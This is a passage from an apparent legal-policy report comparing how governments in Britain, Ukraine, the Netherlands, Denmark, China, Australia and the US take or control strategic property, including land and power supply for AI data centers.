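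Owners have a stronger claim to getting their property back in good condition than to getting it back by a particular date. The 1936 shipping law required the government to restore a borrowed vessel "in a condition at least as good as when taken", apart from ordinary wear, or to pay for the reconditioning. It expressly ruled out payment for other losses. The Kimball award followed the same approach without such a statute, because the justices reasoned that an ordinary tenant would pay for unusual damage. The Army returned the Kimball plant on March 23, 1946, three months before the last yearly term ended, but the jury had already awarded rent through June.

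### Land kept after the emergency, and Crichel Down

An American owner who has lost full title usually has no right to buy the land back, as the Los Alamos homesteaders learned. Britain adopted a rule on buying land back after a scandal over Crichel Down, 725 acres in Dorset that the Air Ministry bought for a bombing range before the Second World War. A N.Z. Press Association report, *British Minister Resigns*, described the land as requisitioned. But the agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, told the Commons that the Air Ministry had bought 15 acres by compulsion and the rest under threat of compulsion, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament.

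After the war the land passed to the Ministry of Agriculture. According to Local Government Lawyer, the Ministry raised the price so far above market value that the former owners could not afford to buy the land, then leased it to someone else. In April 1953 a firm of land agents told the Commissioners of Crown Lands that the neighboring owners would pay about £21,000 for it in lots, and asked them not to tell the Ministry.

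The finances did not help the ministry's case. One member of Parliament said that somebody had offered £2,000 a year for the bare land before the government spent £34,000 on it. The tenant officials chose agreed to pay £1,020 for the first year and £2,150 a year after that. If the member was right, the spending raised the annual rent by £150 from the second year.

A public inquiry criticized the officials, and Dugdale announced that the former owners' successors could buy the land. He resigned on July 20, 1954. A week later Prime Minister Winston Churchill told the Commons that the government had just announced a new policy on disposing of land it had acquired by compulsion.

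The policy continues in the UK government's *The Crichel Down Rules* (2024). Departments in England must follow these rules, though they are not statutory. A department that no longer needs land must normally offer it first to the former owner or to whoever would have inherited it. Under the rules, a sale counts as made under threat of compulsion if the department had the power to take the land, even if it never mentioned that power, unless the owner had already put the land up for sale. Local Government Lawyer describes a case in which a court applied the obligation to offer land back to a site that its owner had sold voluntarily for the Crossrail railway.

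Much of the land used for a strategic project would fall under the exceptions to the duty to offer land back. The duty does not apply if the land's character has materially changed, for example because someone has built offices on open fields, though it still covers any unchanged part. It also does not apply if a minister decides that another department needs the site. The duty lapses after 25 years for non-agricultural land and for farmland acquired since October 30, 1992, but has no time limit for farmland acquired between 1935 and that date. Under these rules, the families who lost farms at Los Alamos and Hanford in the 1940s would have faced no deadline, and could normally have expected an offer whenever the government released land whose character had not changed. Owners of farmland taken for a project today would lose the right to an offer after 25 years.

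Former owners have two months to say whether they want the land back, and they pay its current market value. The Air Ministry paid about £12,000 for Crichel Down. By the land agents' estimate, buying it back in 1953 would have cost the former owners about three-quarters more than they had received.

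## How other governments take strategic sites and companies

Other governments have used methods that American officials rarely or never tried. Britain gave its ministers one broad wartime power over almost all property, Ukraine took companies' shares without occupying their plants, and the Dutch government blocked a chipmaker's decisions without changing its ownership. Owners face much the same questions as in the United States: what triggers the power, who decides, what the state can take, what it pays, and when control ends.

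### Britain in the two world wars

In 1916 the British Army took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London as offices for the Royal Flying Corps. It offered the owners a discretionary payment but denied that it owed them anything. When the owners sued, the government relied on the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers inherit from the monarch and use without Parliament's approval. It argued that these powers let the Crown take land for defence without compensating the owners.

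The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the hotel's owners in *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920). The Defence Act 1842 already let the government take land for defense and gave owners a right to compensation. The judges held that ministers could not use the royal prerogative to avoid the conditions of a statute covering the same power. Justice Jackson reasoned similarly about the American steel mills in 1952, though the steel companies wanted their property back, while the hotel's owners wanted payment for its use.

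British owners have less protection than American ones because Parliament can abolish their right to compensation. In 1942 British forces blew up the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The House of Lords held in 1964, by three votes to two, that the Crown owed compensation, the opposite of the American result in the Caltex case. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to such compensation, including for claims already under way. Congress could not have overturned a ruling based on the Fifth Amendment this way.

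Parliament passed Britain's main emergency law of the Second World War, the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, on August 24, 1939, ten days before Britain declared war. It let the government make regulations for public safety, defense, essential supplies and the conduct of any war. Under those regulations, officials could take possession or control of any property or business, and take ownership of any property except land. To act, the government needed little more than its own judgment that a step was necessary or expedient.

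Courts rarely questioned that judgment. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the requisition of its factory, arguing among other things that a civil servant had made the decision without the minister considering it. The Court of Appeal held that senior officials may act in a minister's name and that judges could not review whether the factory was needed if officials had acted in good faith. An American owner could at least ask a court whether the company had received a valid order and refused it.

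A second statute, the Compensation (Defence) Act 1939, set the payments. For land, owners received the rent a tenant would have paid under a lease granted just before the government moved in, plus the cost of damage beyond fair wear and tear. A tribunal settled disputes. Owners received nothing for lost customers, so the Kimball family's laundry in Nebraska would have received less under the British rules.

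The government could also take a whole company by taking its shares. It did this in March 1943 to Short Brothers, which made the Stirling bomber, because the aircraft ministry was dissatisfied with the management. The regulation set the price at what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Shareholders argued that they should divide the value of the entire business, since the government was getting all of it. In *Short v Treasury Commissioners* (1948) the House of Lords disagreed and valued each holding separately. A small block of shares carries no control, so this method usually costs the government less than buying the company would.

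Parliament had to renew the 1939 Act every year and let it lapse in early 1946, though later laws kept many of the controls in force. The government did not always return the land it had taken. The War Office cleared the Dorset village of Tyneham in December 1943 for tank training, and its residents expected to return after the war. The government bought the land compulsorily a few years later, and the Army kept it as a firing range.

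Britain's current general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, covers war, terrorism and serious threats to human welfare or the environment. It lets ministers make regulations to requisition or confiscate property, "with or without compensation". The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and they last at most 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. These limits make the Act better suited to short emergencies such as floods than to supporting a steelworks for years.

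### Ukrainian shares under martial law

Ukraine's high command ordered the forced transfer of shares in five companies in early November 2022, about eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion began. The five were the aircraft and helicopter engine maker Motor Sich, the oil producer Ukrnafta, the refiner Ukrtatnafta, the truck maker AvtoKrAZ and the transformer maker Zaporizhtransformator. Officials put the Defense Ministry in charge of the shares and said the armed forces needed the companies to work around the clock.

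The legal authority was a 2012 Ukrainian law on taking property under martial law or a state of emergency. Once the president declares martial law and parliament approves it, the military command can take property without first going to court. The constitution normally requires the state to pay before it takes property. It allows payment afterward only under martial law or a state of emergency, and the state must still pay the full value.

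Taking shares left each business with its contracts, staff and records, as it had with Eldorado in Canada. That mattered at Motor Sich, whose main works are in the city of Zaporizhzhia, close to the front line.

Owners may have to wait a long time for their money. The 2012 law requires a valuation when the state takes the property, and the owner can dispute it in court. If the state has not paid in advance, it has five budget years after martial law ends to pay. If the property still exists when martial law ends, the former owner can sue to get it back. The defense minister said in 2022 that the state would either return the shares or pay for them.

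The valuation date could greatly affect the owners' compensation. Russian missiles put Ukrtatnafta's refinery at Kremenchuk out of action in April 2022, seven months before the transfer. If the state paid the owners for the refinery as it stood in November, they would bear the loss from the bombing, and the state would get any increase in value from repairing it. If the state returns the shares instead, someone will have to decide who pays for the repairs.

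Motor Sich was already the subject of a dispute when Ukraine took it under martial law in 2022. Chinese investors led by Beijing Skyrizon had bought a majority of its shares, and a Ukrainian court froze their stake in 2017 while the security service investigated. In January 2021 President Volodymyr Zelensky imposed sanctions on Skyrizon. The investors demanded $3.5 billion from Ukraine under its investment treaty with China, and later raised the figure to $4.5 billion. They began the claim before the taking, so it mainly concerns Ukraine's peacetime measures against them. The taking complicates the case because Ukraine can defend it as a wartime necessity but cannot easily defend the 2017 freeze that way.

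### The Dutch order on Nexperia

The Chinese technology company Wingtech owns Nexperia, which is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and mass-produces simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On September 30, 2025, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economic affairs minister, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before.

The Dutch order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for one year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could block or reverse Nexperia decisions that might harm the company's future as a Dutch and European business (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Nexperia's owner did not change, and production continued as usual.

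The ministry used the Act, which exists to keep goods available in an emergency, because it feared a future shortage of Nexperia's chips. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) describes the ministry's concern that poor governance, including improper transfers, was putting technology and production capacity in Europe at risk. The government attributed that risk to Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had also founded Wingtech.

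This was an unusual use of a law written for physical goods. The powers listed in Wikiwand's *Goods Availability Act* include ordering an owner to alter goods, maintain them, or stop using them up without a permit. A company could reasonably question whether a power over goods lets a minister veto its board's decisions. The Act also entitles anyone who loses money because of an order to compensation, first through talks with the minister and, if those fail, through a special commission.

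China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia chips. The company makes much of its silicon in Europe but packages most of its chips in China, so the block stopped production lines at European carmakers for several weeks (Dutch News, 2026). An order meant to protect the chip supply had led to a shortage, though the minister could reply that he was guarding against a permanent loss.

Karremans suspended the order on November 19, 2025, 50 days into a one-year term that would have ended on September 30, 2026. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presented the suspension as a constructive step after China had acted to restore supplies. Karremans also said he no longer feared that Nexperia would move its headquarters out of Nijmegen. Both explanations may be true, but the first suggests that pressure on car production worked.

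#### The court case that outlasted the order

Wingtech lost more control through an ordinary company-law case than through the minister's order. Nexperia's other directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In October 2025 the chamber found good reason to doubt that the company was being run properly. It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with an administrator, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. The Dutch government said it had no part in the case.

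In February 2026 the chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and upheld Zhang's suspension (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension*, 2026). The chamber said its ruling did not concern the minister's order, according to Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website. The case therefore did not test the order's legality, and Wingtech could not end the court's measures by getting the order lifted. The chamber left one share with Wingtech's holding company so that the owner could still attend shareholder meetings and see company information.

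The dispute then moved to China, where Nexperia's subsidiaries had stopped taking instructions from the company's headquarters in Nijmegen in October 2025. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan under China's law against foreign sanctions, seeking control of the assets and 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in damages. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that the court froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. The Chinese plants have been qualifying local suppliers of silicon wafers, so they may eventually be able to operate without the Dutch headquarters.

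In November, Nexperia sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). On November 11, the Enterprise Chamber imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, including a requirement to withdraw some of its claims in China. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (Global Times, 2026). Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China.

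Each country's courts can therefore control the part of the company on their own territory. Wingtech's revenue in the first half of 2026 fell by more than 90 percent from a year earlier, and its auditor could not verify 57 percent of its assets, most of them inside Nexperia. The Dutch compensation rule is unlikely to cover much of Wingtech's loss, because it applies to losses from a minister's order that lasted 50 days, while the court's measures have lasted more than a year.

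### British Steel, from directions to ownership

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe have Britain's last two blast furnaces, and the country cannot make steel from iron ore without them. Jingye, a Chinese steel group, bought the company for £70 million in 2020 and promised to invest £1.2 billion over ten years, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. In 2025 Jingye said the furnaces were losing about £700,000 a day and warned that it might close them. A furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart, so the government had little time to act.

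UK ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday, April 12, 2025, and it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Take Note* (2025) records the minister in the House of Lords saying that the government had deliberately kept the bill narrow and left out property rights, and that the bill was "not about nationalisation".

The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the business secretary intervene when steelmaking assets in England have gone out of use or may do so, taking account of the public interest in keeping them running. According to the Act's official notes, the minister can direct a company to sign contracts, make payments or stay out of insolvency proceedings. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, officials can enter the works and do anything its managers could do. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse can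 be punished by up to two years in prison.

Jingye kept its shares but lost control of the business. According to the notes, the government can also recover its expenses under the control power from the company as a debt. By contrast, an American owner such as Pewee Coal could claim losses caused by government orders. Compensation for Jingye depended on regulations that ministers had the power to make. In March 2026 a minister said that the compensation scheme would be available once the government's intervention ended, according to Parallel Parliament's *Jingye Group* (2026). The 2025 Act set no date for the intervention to end.

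The Act also passed without most of the safeguards that members of the Lords had proposed. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* (2025) describes how the Lords gave up votes on four protective amendments in exchange for the minister's promise, which was not legally binding, to update Parliament every four sitting weeks.

By May 2026 the government had provided British Steel with £484 million in working capital. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, put the cost of the rescue at about £1.3 million a day, according to Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* (2026). That is almost twice the daily loss that Jingye had claimed, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one measures public spending and the other a company's losses.

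#### The 2026 nationalization

After talks with Jingye on a sale failed, the government introduced a bill on May 14, 2026, to let it nationalise steel companies if a public interest test was met, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2026). The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act became law on July 15. Logistics Manager's *British Steel brought into public ownership* (2026) reports that a minister signed the transfer regulations the same day and that the state owned British Steel by July 16.

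In the House of Commons debate printed in Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026), the minister apologized that the regulations had come into force before the government could lay them before Parliament. The government had wanted the transfer to happen outside working hours to protect the company's operations and because the matter was commercially and diplomatically sensitive.

Parliament added some limits. Ministers must consider the likely cost before using the transfer powers, and Parliament can extend those powers by only two years at a time, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026). The time limit applies to future transfers and does not return British Steel to private hands. Some MPs wanted to require ministers to look for a private buyer, but the final amendments the minister described did not include that duty.

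An independent valuer will decide how much compensation Jingye receives, and the minister said in July that the amount "could be nil". The valuer must take environmental and safety liabilities into account. For example, if the works would sell for £300 million but cleaning up the site would cost £400 million, a buyer would pay nothing for the company, and Jingye would receive no compensation. In a statement carried by AAP, Jingye said the government had refused reasonable compensation on the ground that British Steel had "no value". Jingye objects that it had invested substantial money in the plant and was already carrying out a plan to transform it when the government stepped in.

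Jingye has two possible legal arguments besides disputing the valuation. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, but in *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986) the European Court of Human Rights accepted British compensation for nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies that the owners thought far too low. The court held that a state pursuing economic reform may pay less than full market value. It also noted that general principles of international law protect foreign owners but not a state's own citizens, so *Lithgow* is a weaker precedent against a Chinese company than against a British one.

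The other argument rests on the 1986 investment treaty between Britain and China. Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reports that Jingye started consultations under the treaty in July. The treaty lets an investor take a dispute over the amount of compensation to arbitration after six months of failed talks. If the July notice started that period, it ends in January 2027. Jingye was still publicly demanding compensation in late August.

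The state now runs British Steel as a business. *British Steel acquires Liberty Merchant Bar assets in Scunthorpe* (Tükenmez, 2026) reported on December 1 that the company had bought the assets of a neighboring mill that stopped work in 2024. The company said the purchase would clear an obstacle to redeveloping the site. The purchase suggests that the government does not plan to give up ownership soon, although ministers still want private investors to help pay for new equipment.

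### Denmark's rocket fuel plant

A government that wants a new plant may need to remove delays more than to take property. In September 2025 Denmark announced that Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of drones and missiles, would produce solid rocket fuel next to Skrydstrup air base in southern Jutland, where Danish fighter jets are stationed. The factory would be out of range of most Russian attacks on Ukraine, and Fire Point had good reason to cooperate.

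Ordinary planning and environmental rules would have taken too long for the company to start on December 1, its first target. Under a 2025 law, the Danish government can exempt construction projects from such rules if they have important defense or civil preparedness purposes. Danish news outlets counted more than 20 laws and regulations that the government planned to set aside for the plant. The exemption depends on a judgment about the project's purpose, and Denmark was not at war.

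Neighbors are the most affected, since they would normally learn about an explosives plant through the planning process and could object there. They keep their land, so the state owes them no compensation merely for taking away their chance to object. The American counterpart is Congress's waiver of environmental laws for border barriers, which also left the decision about each project to the executive.

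Even when the Danish government sets aside planning rules, section 73 of the constitution lets it expropriate land only under a statute, in the public interest and for full compensation. Owners can challenge both the legality of the expropriation and the amount of compensation in court. An unusual provision also lets one-third of parliament's members delay an expropriation bill that has passed until voters have elected a new parliament and that parliament has passed it again. A government that needs land quickly therefore does better to find a willing seller or use existing expropriation powers.

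### Requisition under China's mobilization law

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 applies once the state decides to mobilize. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's legislature, can decide on general or partial mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. The president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can take the necessary measures before reporting to the Standing Committee.

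Requisition is meant for cases when stockpiled supplies cannot meet the need in time. The armed forces submit their request to the local government, which carries out the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a receipt. Every organization and individual has a duty to accept requisition. Exempt property includes people's homes and daily necessities, as well as schools, hospitals and nurseries, but the list of exemptions does not mention foreign-owned businesses.

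The law defines "civilian resources" as the facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations and individuals use for production, services and daily life. It does not name computing capacity, data centers or chips, but the definition is broad enough to cover them, since a data center is a facility that provides a service. A separate article lets the cabinet and the Central Military Commission impose special controls on sectors including telecommunications, information networks and energy, which could give them some control over a data center's power and connections without requisitioning the building.

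The Chinese government must return requisitioned property after use and restore anything it has altered. If it cannot, or if the owner has suffered direct economic losses, it pays compensation under state rules. Direct losses probably do not include lost future business, much as American law excludes goodwill when the government takes a building permanently. An owner in China is less likely than one in the United States or Britain to get a court to review whether the requisition was necessary, because the highest political bodies make the decision that triggers it.

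### Australia's power to step into a computer system

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 is the only law in this group written with data centers in mind. It names data storage or processing as one of 11 critical sectors. A 2021 amendment let the government give directions to the operator of an important asset during a serious cyber incident and, as a last resort, have its own specialists work on the operator's systems.

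Australia's home affairs minister can authorize the department's head to demand information or order the operator of a critical asset to act only if a cyber incident has affected the asset, or is likely to affect it. The incident must also pose a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defense or its national security, and the minister must conclude that no existing regulatory system could deal with it effectively. An operator that disobeys an order to act risks up to two years in prison.

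The home affairs minister also needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defense minister to send in government specialists, and must find that the operator is unwilling or unable to respond properly. The specialists come from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. They can read, copy and change data, install software, and disconnect or remove computers. An authorization lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another.

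In 2024 Parliament extended the power to give directions to other serious incidents, such as physical damage, but the hands-on power still covers only cyber incidents. The data storage sector mainly covers commercial providers that hold important data for governments or other critical infrastructure, so a data center that its owner uses only for its own work may fall outside it.

The Act does not transfer ownership and is not designed to put a facility to a new use. Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when a federal law acquires property, but a government that spends two weeks removing malicious software from a company's servers has probably acquired nothing. If it took and kept the servers, the owner would have a much stronger claim. Owners cannot challenge these decisions under the ordinary statute for reviewing administrative decisions, but the constitution still lets them ask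 the High Court to stop officials from exceeding their powers.

### The powers compared

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | What the state can take or control | Payment | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939 | Government's judgment that a step was needed for war, safety or supplies | Ministers and their officials | Use of land; any business or goods; shares | Rent and repairs for land; market value for shares | Act lapsed in 1946; government kept some land |
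| Ukraine, 2012 law on forced transfer | Martial law or state of emergency | Military command | Any property, including shares | Full value, up to five budget years after martial law ends | Return through a court if the property still exists |
| Netherlands, Goods Availability Act 1952 | Risk that goods will be unavailable in an emergency | Minister | Control of goods; at Nexperia, a veto over company decisions | Losses caused by the order, set by talks or a commission | One-year order, suspended after 50 days |
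| Britain, Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | Steelmaking assets out of use or at risk, and the public interest | Business secretary | Control of assets, without ownership | Scheme promised for after the intervention | No fixed date; British Steel passed to state ownership |
| Britain, Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 | Public interest test | Business secretary, by regulations | Ownership of steel companies or their operations | Independent valuation, possibly nil | Transfer powers need renewal every two years; ownership has no end date |
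| Denmark, 2025 defense construction law | Important defense or preparedness purpose | Government | Nothing; it sets aside planning and environmental rules | None for the lost rules; full compensation if the state takes land | Exemption is for one project |
| China, National Defense Mobilization Law 2010 | Mobilization for a threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security | Standing Committee; in urgent cases the cabinet and Central Military Commission | Use of facilities, equipment, premises and materials | Direct losses, and property not returned or restored | Return after use |
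| Australia, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Serious cyber incident that no other regulator can handle; for directions, other serious incidents too | Home affairs minister, with two other ministers for hands-on intervention | Temporary access to computer systems, data and equipment | Just terms if the state acquires property | 20 days for each authorization |

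## Getting land and power for data centers

Denmark set aside planning rules for its rocket fuel plant, and the United States has done something similar for AI data centers. The federal government leases out land it already owns and pays for some of the power supply. President Trump has declared two national emergencies over energy since January 2025, but the government has not used either to take private land. Forced sales happen mostly outside data center sites, where utilities and pipeline companies that need routes across private property can ask a court to order a sale.

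### Leasing federal land

In April 2025 the Department of Energy listed 16 of its sites that could hold data centers. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory; Oak Ridge, Tennessee; the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky; and the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina. The government condemned much of this land for the atomic program and has owned it since. Private data centers could therefore be built on some of the land the Army took from Tennessee farmers in 1942, and the farmers' heirs have no right to buy it back.

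The armed forces lease land under 10 U.S.C. 2667, which covers property that a base still needs but does not fully use. These leases normally last no more than five years, and the government can revoke them at any time. The secretary of a military department can waive both conditions by finding that doing so would promote national defense or serve the public interest. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that recent Army offers allowed terms of up to 50 years.

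| Site | Size of the offer or project | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Campus costing about $100 billion | Partnership announced July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of generation | Amentum, an engineering contractor, chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Idaho National Laboratory (Energy) | Sites for data centers and power plants | Proposals requested September 2025 |
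| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | 1,384 acres, 3 gigawatts | Carlyle, an investment firm, chosen in March 2026 to negotiate |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | 1,201 acres | CyrusOne, a data center company, chosen in March 2026 to negotiate |
| Five Air Force bases | About 3,100 acres, more than 2,100 of them at Edwards in California | Offered October 2025; no proposals for Arnold in Tennessee |
| Three installations in Alaska (Air Force) | One or more data centers | Early steps, April 2026 |
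| Nine Army bases | Power plants, with data centers optional | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

Most of these projects do not yet have a signed lease. NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons program, stressed that choosing Amentum was not a final award. The Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) described the Fort Bliss and Dugway selections as the start of exclusive negotiations. The Army hoped to have the first computers running at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027 and at Dugway in 2029.

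Developers turned down some of the military land offered for data centers. Miller, in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, reported that none of the companies in the Air Force's competition would bid for the site at Arnold Air Force Base. According to the National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026), the 2025 offers had mixed results because developers could find private sites without federal leasing rules, environmental reviews and base security checks.

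Electricity is harder to find than land. In its November 2026 offer at nine bases, the Army mainly seeks power plants and rules out data centers without one. A developer must be able to supply the base within an hour of a grid failure and continue for at least 14 days. It must also find its own customers, because the Army does not promise to buy the electricity or the computing. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) also reports that the Army made conditional awards in September for power plants at six other bases.

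A proposed data center at Fort Bliss would need 3 gigawatts by 2029, more than the roughly 2.9 gigawatts El Paso Electric can generate for its entire service area, according to WTOP News' *Proposed Fort Bliss data center could use more power* (2026). Army officials thought natural gas turbines were the most likely power source but had not decided whether the site would connect to the regional grid. Local water managers had only preliminary information.

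A lease gives the government some control without a seizure, since it can inspect the site and write conditions into the contract. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that in its earlier offers, the Army also expected computing power in return for the land. But the tenant owns the machines and chooses the other customers. If the government revoked the lease, it would get its land back but have no right to the chips.

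### The energy emergency of January 2025

On January 20, 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, attributes the emergency to inadequate production, an unreliable grid and rising demand from new technology. Its list of energy resources includes oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower, among others, but omits wind and solar.

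Trump told agencies to use any lawful powers they had to speed energy projects. An agency that concluded it needed federal eminent domain or the Defense Production Act was to send the president a recommendation through the national security adviser. This instruction does not authorize agencies to condemn property, so an agency still needs a statute that covers the land and the purpose.

In March 2026 Trump narrowed the requirement that agencies consult him. Under the Federal Register's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), an agency has to recommend action only when the power belongs to the president alone and no president has delegated it. An agency that can already condemn land under its own statute therefore does not need to consult him. This makes it slightly easier for the government to start taking land or facilities for energy, but not to defend the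 taking in court.

The 2025 order also invoked section 2808, the emergency construction power that the first Trump administration used for the border wall. The Army could use it to fix weaknesses in the military's energy supply. A commercial data center would be hard to justify under the section because projects must support the armed forces, and the $100 million cap on domestic projects would cover only a small part of the cost of one large power plant.

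### Federal money for power projects

Trump then offered finance, issuing five determinations on April 20, 2026 under section 303 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government pay for production it considers essential to defense. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the determinations cover grid equipment, large energy projects, petroleum, coal and natural gas, and the help can include grants, loans and purchase commitments.

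The two presidential determinations most relevant to data centers do not mention them. In the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), Trump found that American factories could not supply enough transformers, high-voltage lines and circuit breakers in time. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) covers large energy infrastructure and cites financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers as obstacles. It lists "site acquisition and preparation" among the activities the Energy Department may fund, so federal money could help a developer buy land, but the owner could still refuse to sell.

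The department also gained a way to move a project ahead of others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains that the March order let the department act directly on energy contracts under Title I, which covers priority orders. A priority order could help a utility that needed a transformer quickly.

Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traced the spending to a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025. By late October the Energy Department had set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline. The power lines account for about 8 percent of the money set aside, although Trump gave the shortage of grid capacity as one of his main reasons for acting.

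The Constitution Pipeline, which would carry gas 125 miles from Pennsylvania to New York, shows how a program that takes no property can still lead to takings. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, a company with a federal certificate for an interstate pipeline can condemn land along its route. During Constitution's first attempt, in 2016, crews cut down several hundred of the Holleran family's maple trees in northeastern Pennsylvania while armed federal marshals stood by. New York refused a water permit weeks later, and the company dropped the project in 2020 without building the pipeline.

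### Foreign equipment on the grid

Trump declared a separate emergency over foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage grid on August 26, 2026, in Executive Order 14421. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), cites the growth of data centers and AI as one reason an attack on the power supply would do the country more harm.

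The order relies on the 1977 emergency powers law, which was at issue in the tariff case. If the energy secretary finds a security risk, the secretary can block new purchases of equipment linked to governments under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. The secretary can also require owners to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove equipment they installed before the order, but must first consider reliability and whether safe replacements exist. The department has until December 24 to publish any rules it needs.

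The equipment list includes transformers, grid batteries, backup generators and some uninterruptible power supplies, which data centers use in large numbers. According to a separate article in the National Law Review (2026), data center projects that use such equipment will likely face closer scrutiny. The order could therefore slow the construction that the April determinations were meant to speed up, at least until American factories make more transformers.

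An owner told to remove a transformer would probably get no compensation, because the government would be regulating the equipment rather than acquiring it. The owner might do better by challenging the government's legal authority to issue the order. The 1977 law covers only property in which a foreigner has an interest, and an American utility that paid for a Chinese transformer years ago could argue that no foreigner still has an interest in it. The government might respond that a foreign maintenance contract or remote connection is enough, but its case would be weaker for a transformer with neither.

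### Condemning land for power lines

A data center can choose among many sites, but a power line needs an unbroken route, so a single owner along the way can block it or demand a very high price. For this reason, states have long let utilities condemn land, usually only for an easement, so the owner keeps the land under the wires.

The utility typically asks a state commission to certify that the public needs the power line. It then makes offers to the owners along the route and sues those who refuse. Owners have their best chance of stopping or moving a line during the commission's review, since judges seldom second-guess a finding of need once the lawsuit begins. In many states the utility can also deposit the amount it estimates it owes and enter the land before a jury sets the price, much as the Army did at Oak Ridge.

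Suppose a power line needs a strip 150 feet wide across half a mile of a 100-acre farm worth $10,000 an acre. The strip covers about nine acres. If the easement takes 80 percent of their value, the owner receives roughly $73,000. The owner can also claim for harm to the rest of the farm. If the sight of the towers lowers its value by 5 percent, that adds about $45,000. At trial, the two sides argue mostly about these two percentages.

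A dispute in Maryland shows that compulsion can start as early as the land survey. The energy company PSEG planned a 67-mile, 500,000-volt power line across three counties. Data centers in neighboring northern Virginia were driving up the region's demand for electricity. Many landowners refused to let PSEG's surveyors onto their property, and in April 2025 the company sued dozens of them in federal court, in *PSEG Renewable Transmission LLC v. Arentz Family, LP*.

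PSEG argued that it needed field surveys to complete its application to the state and stay on schedule. It relied on a Maryland statute that lets a body with condemnation power enter land to survey it after trying to notify the owner. The owners answered that the Maryland Public Service Commission had not yet approved the line, so the company did not have condemnation power. On June 20, 2025, Judge Adam Abelson granted a preliminary injunction that let the surveyors enter the land.

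The ruling was preliminary and gave PSEG no easement. Under Maryland law the company still needed the commission's certificate before it could condemn land or build. But the owners had to let surveyors onto their land for a project the state had not found necessary, and the surveys would help the company make its case.

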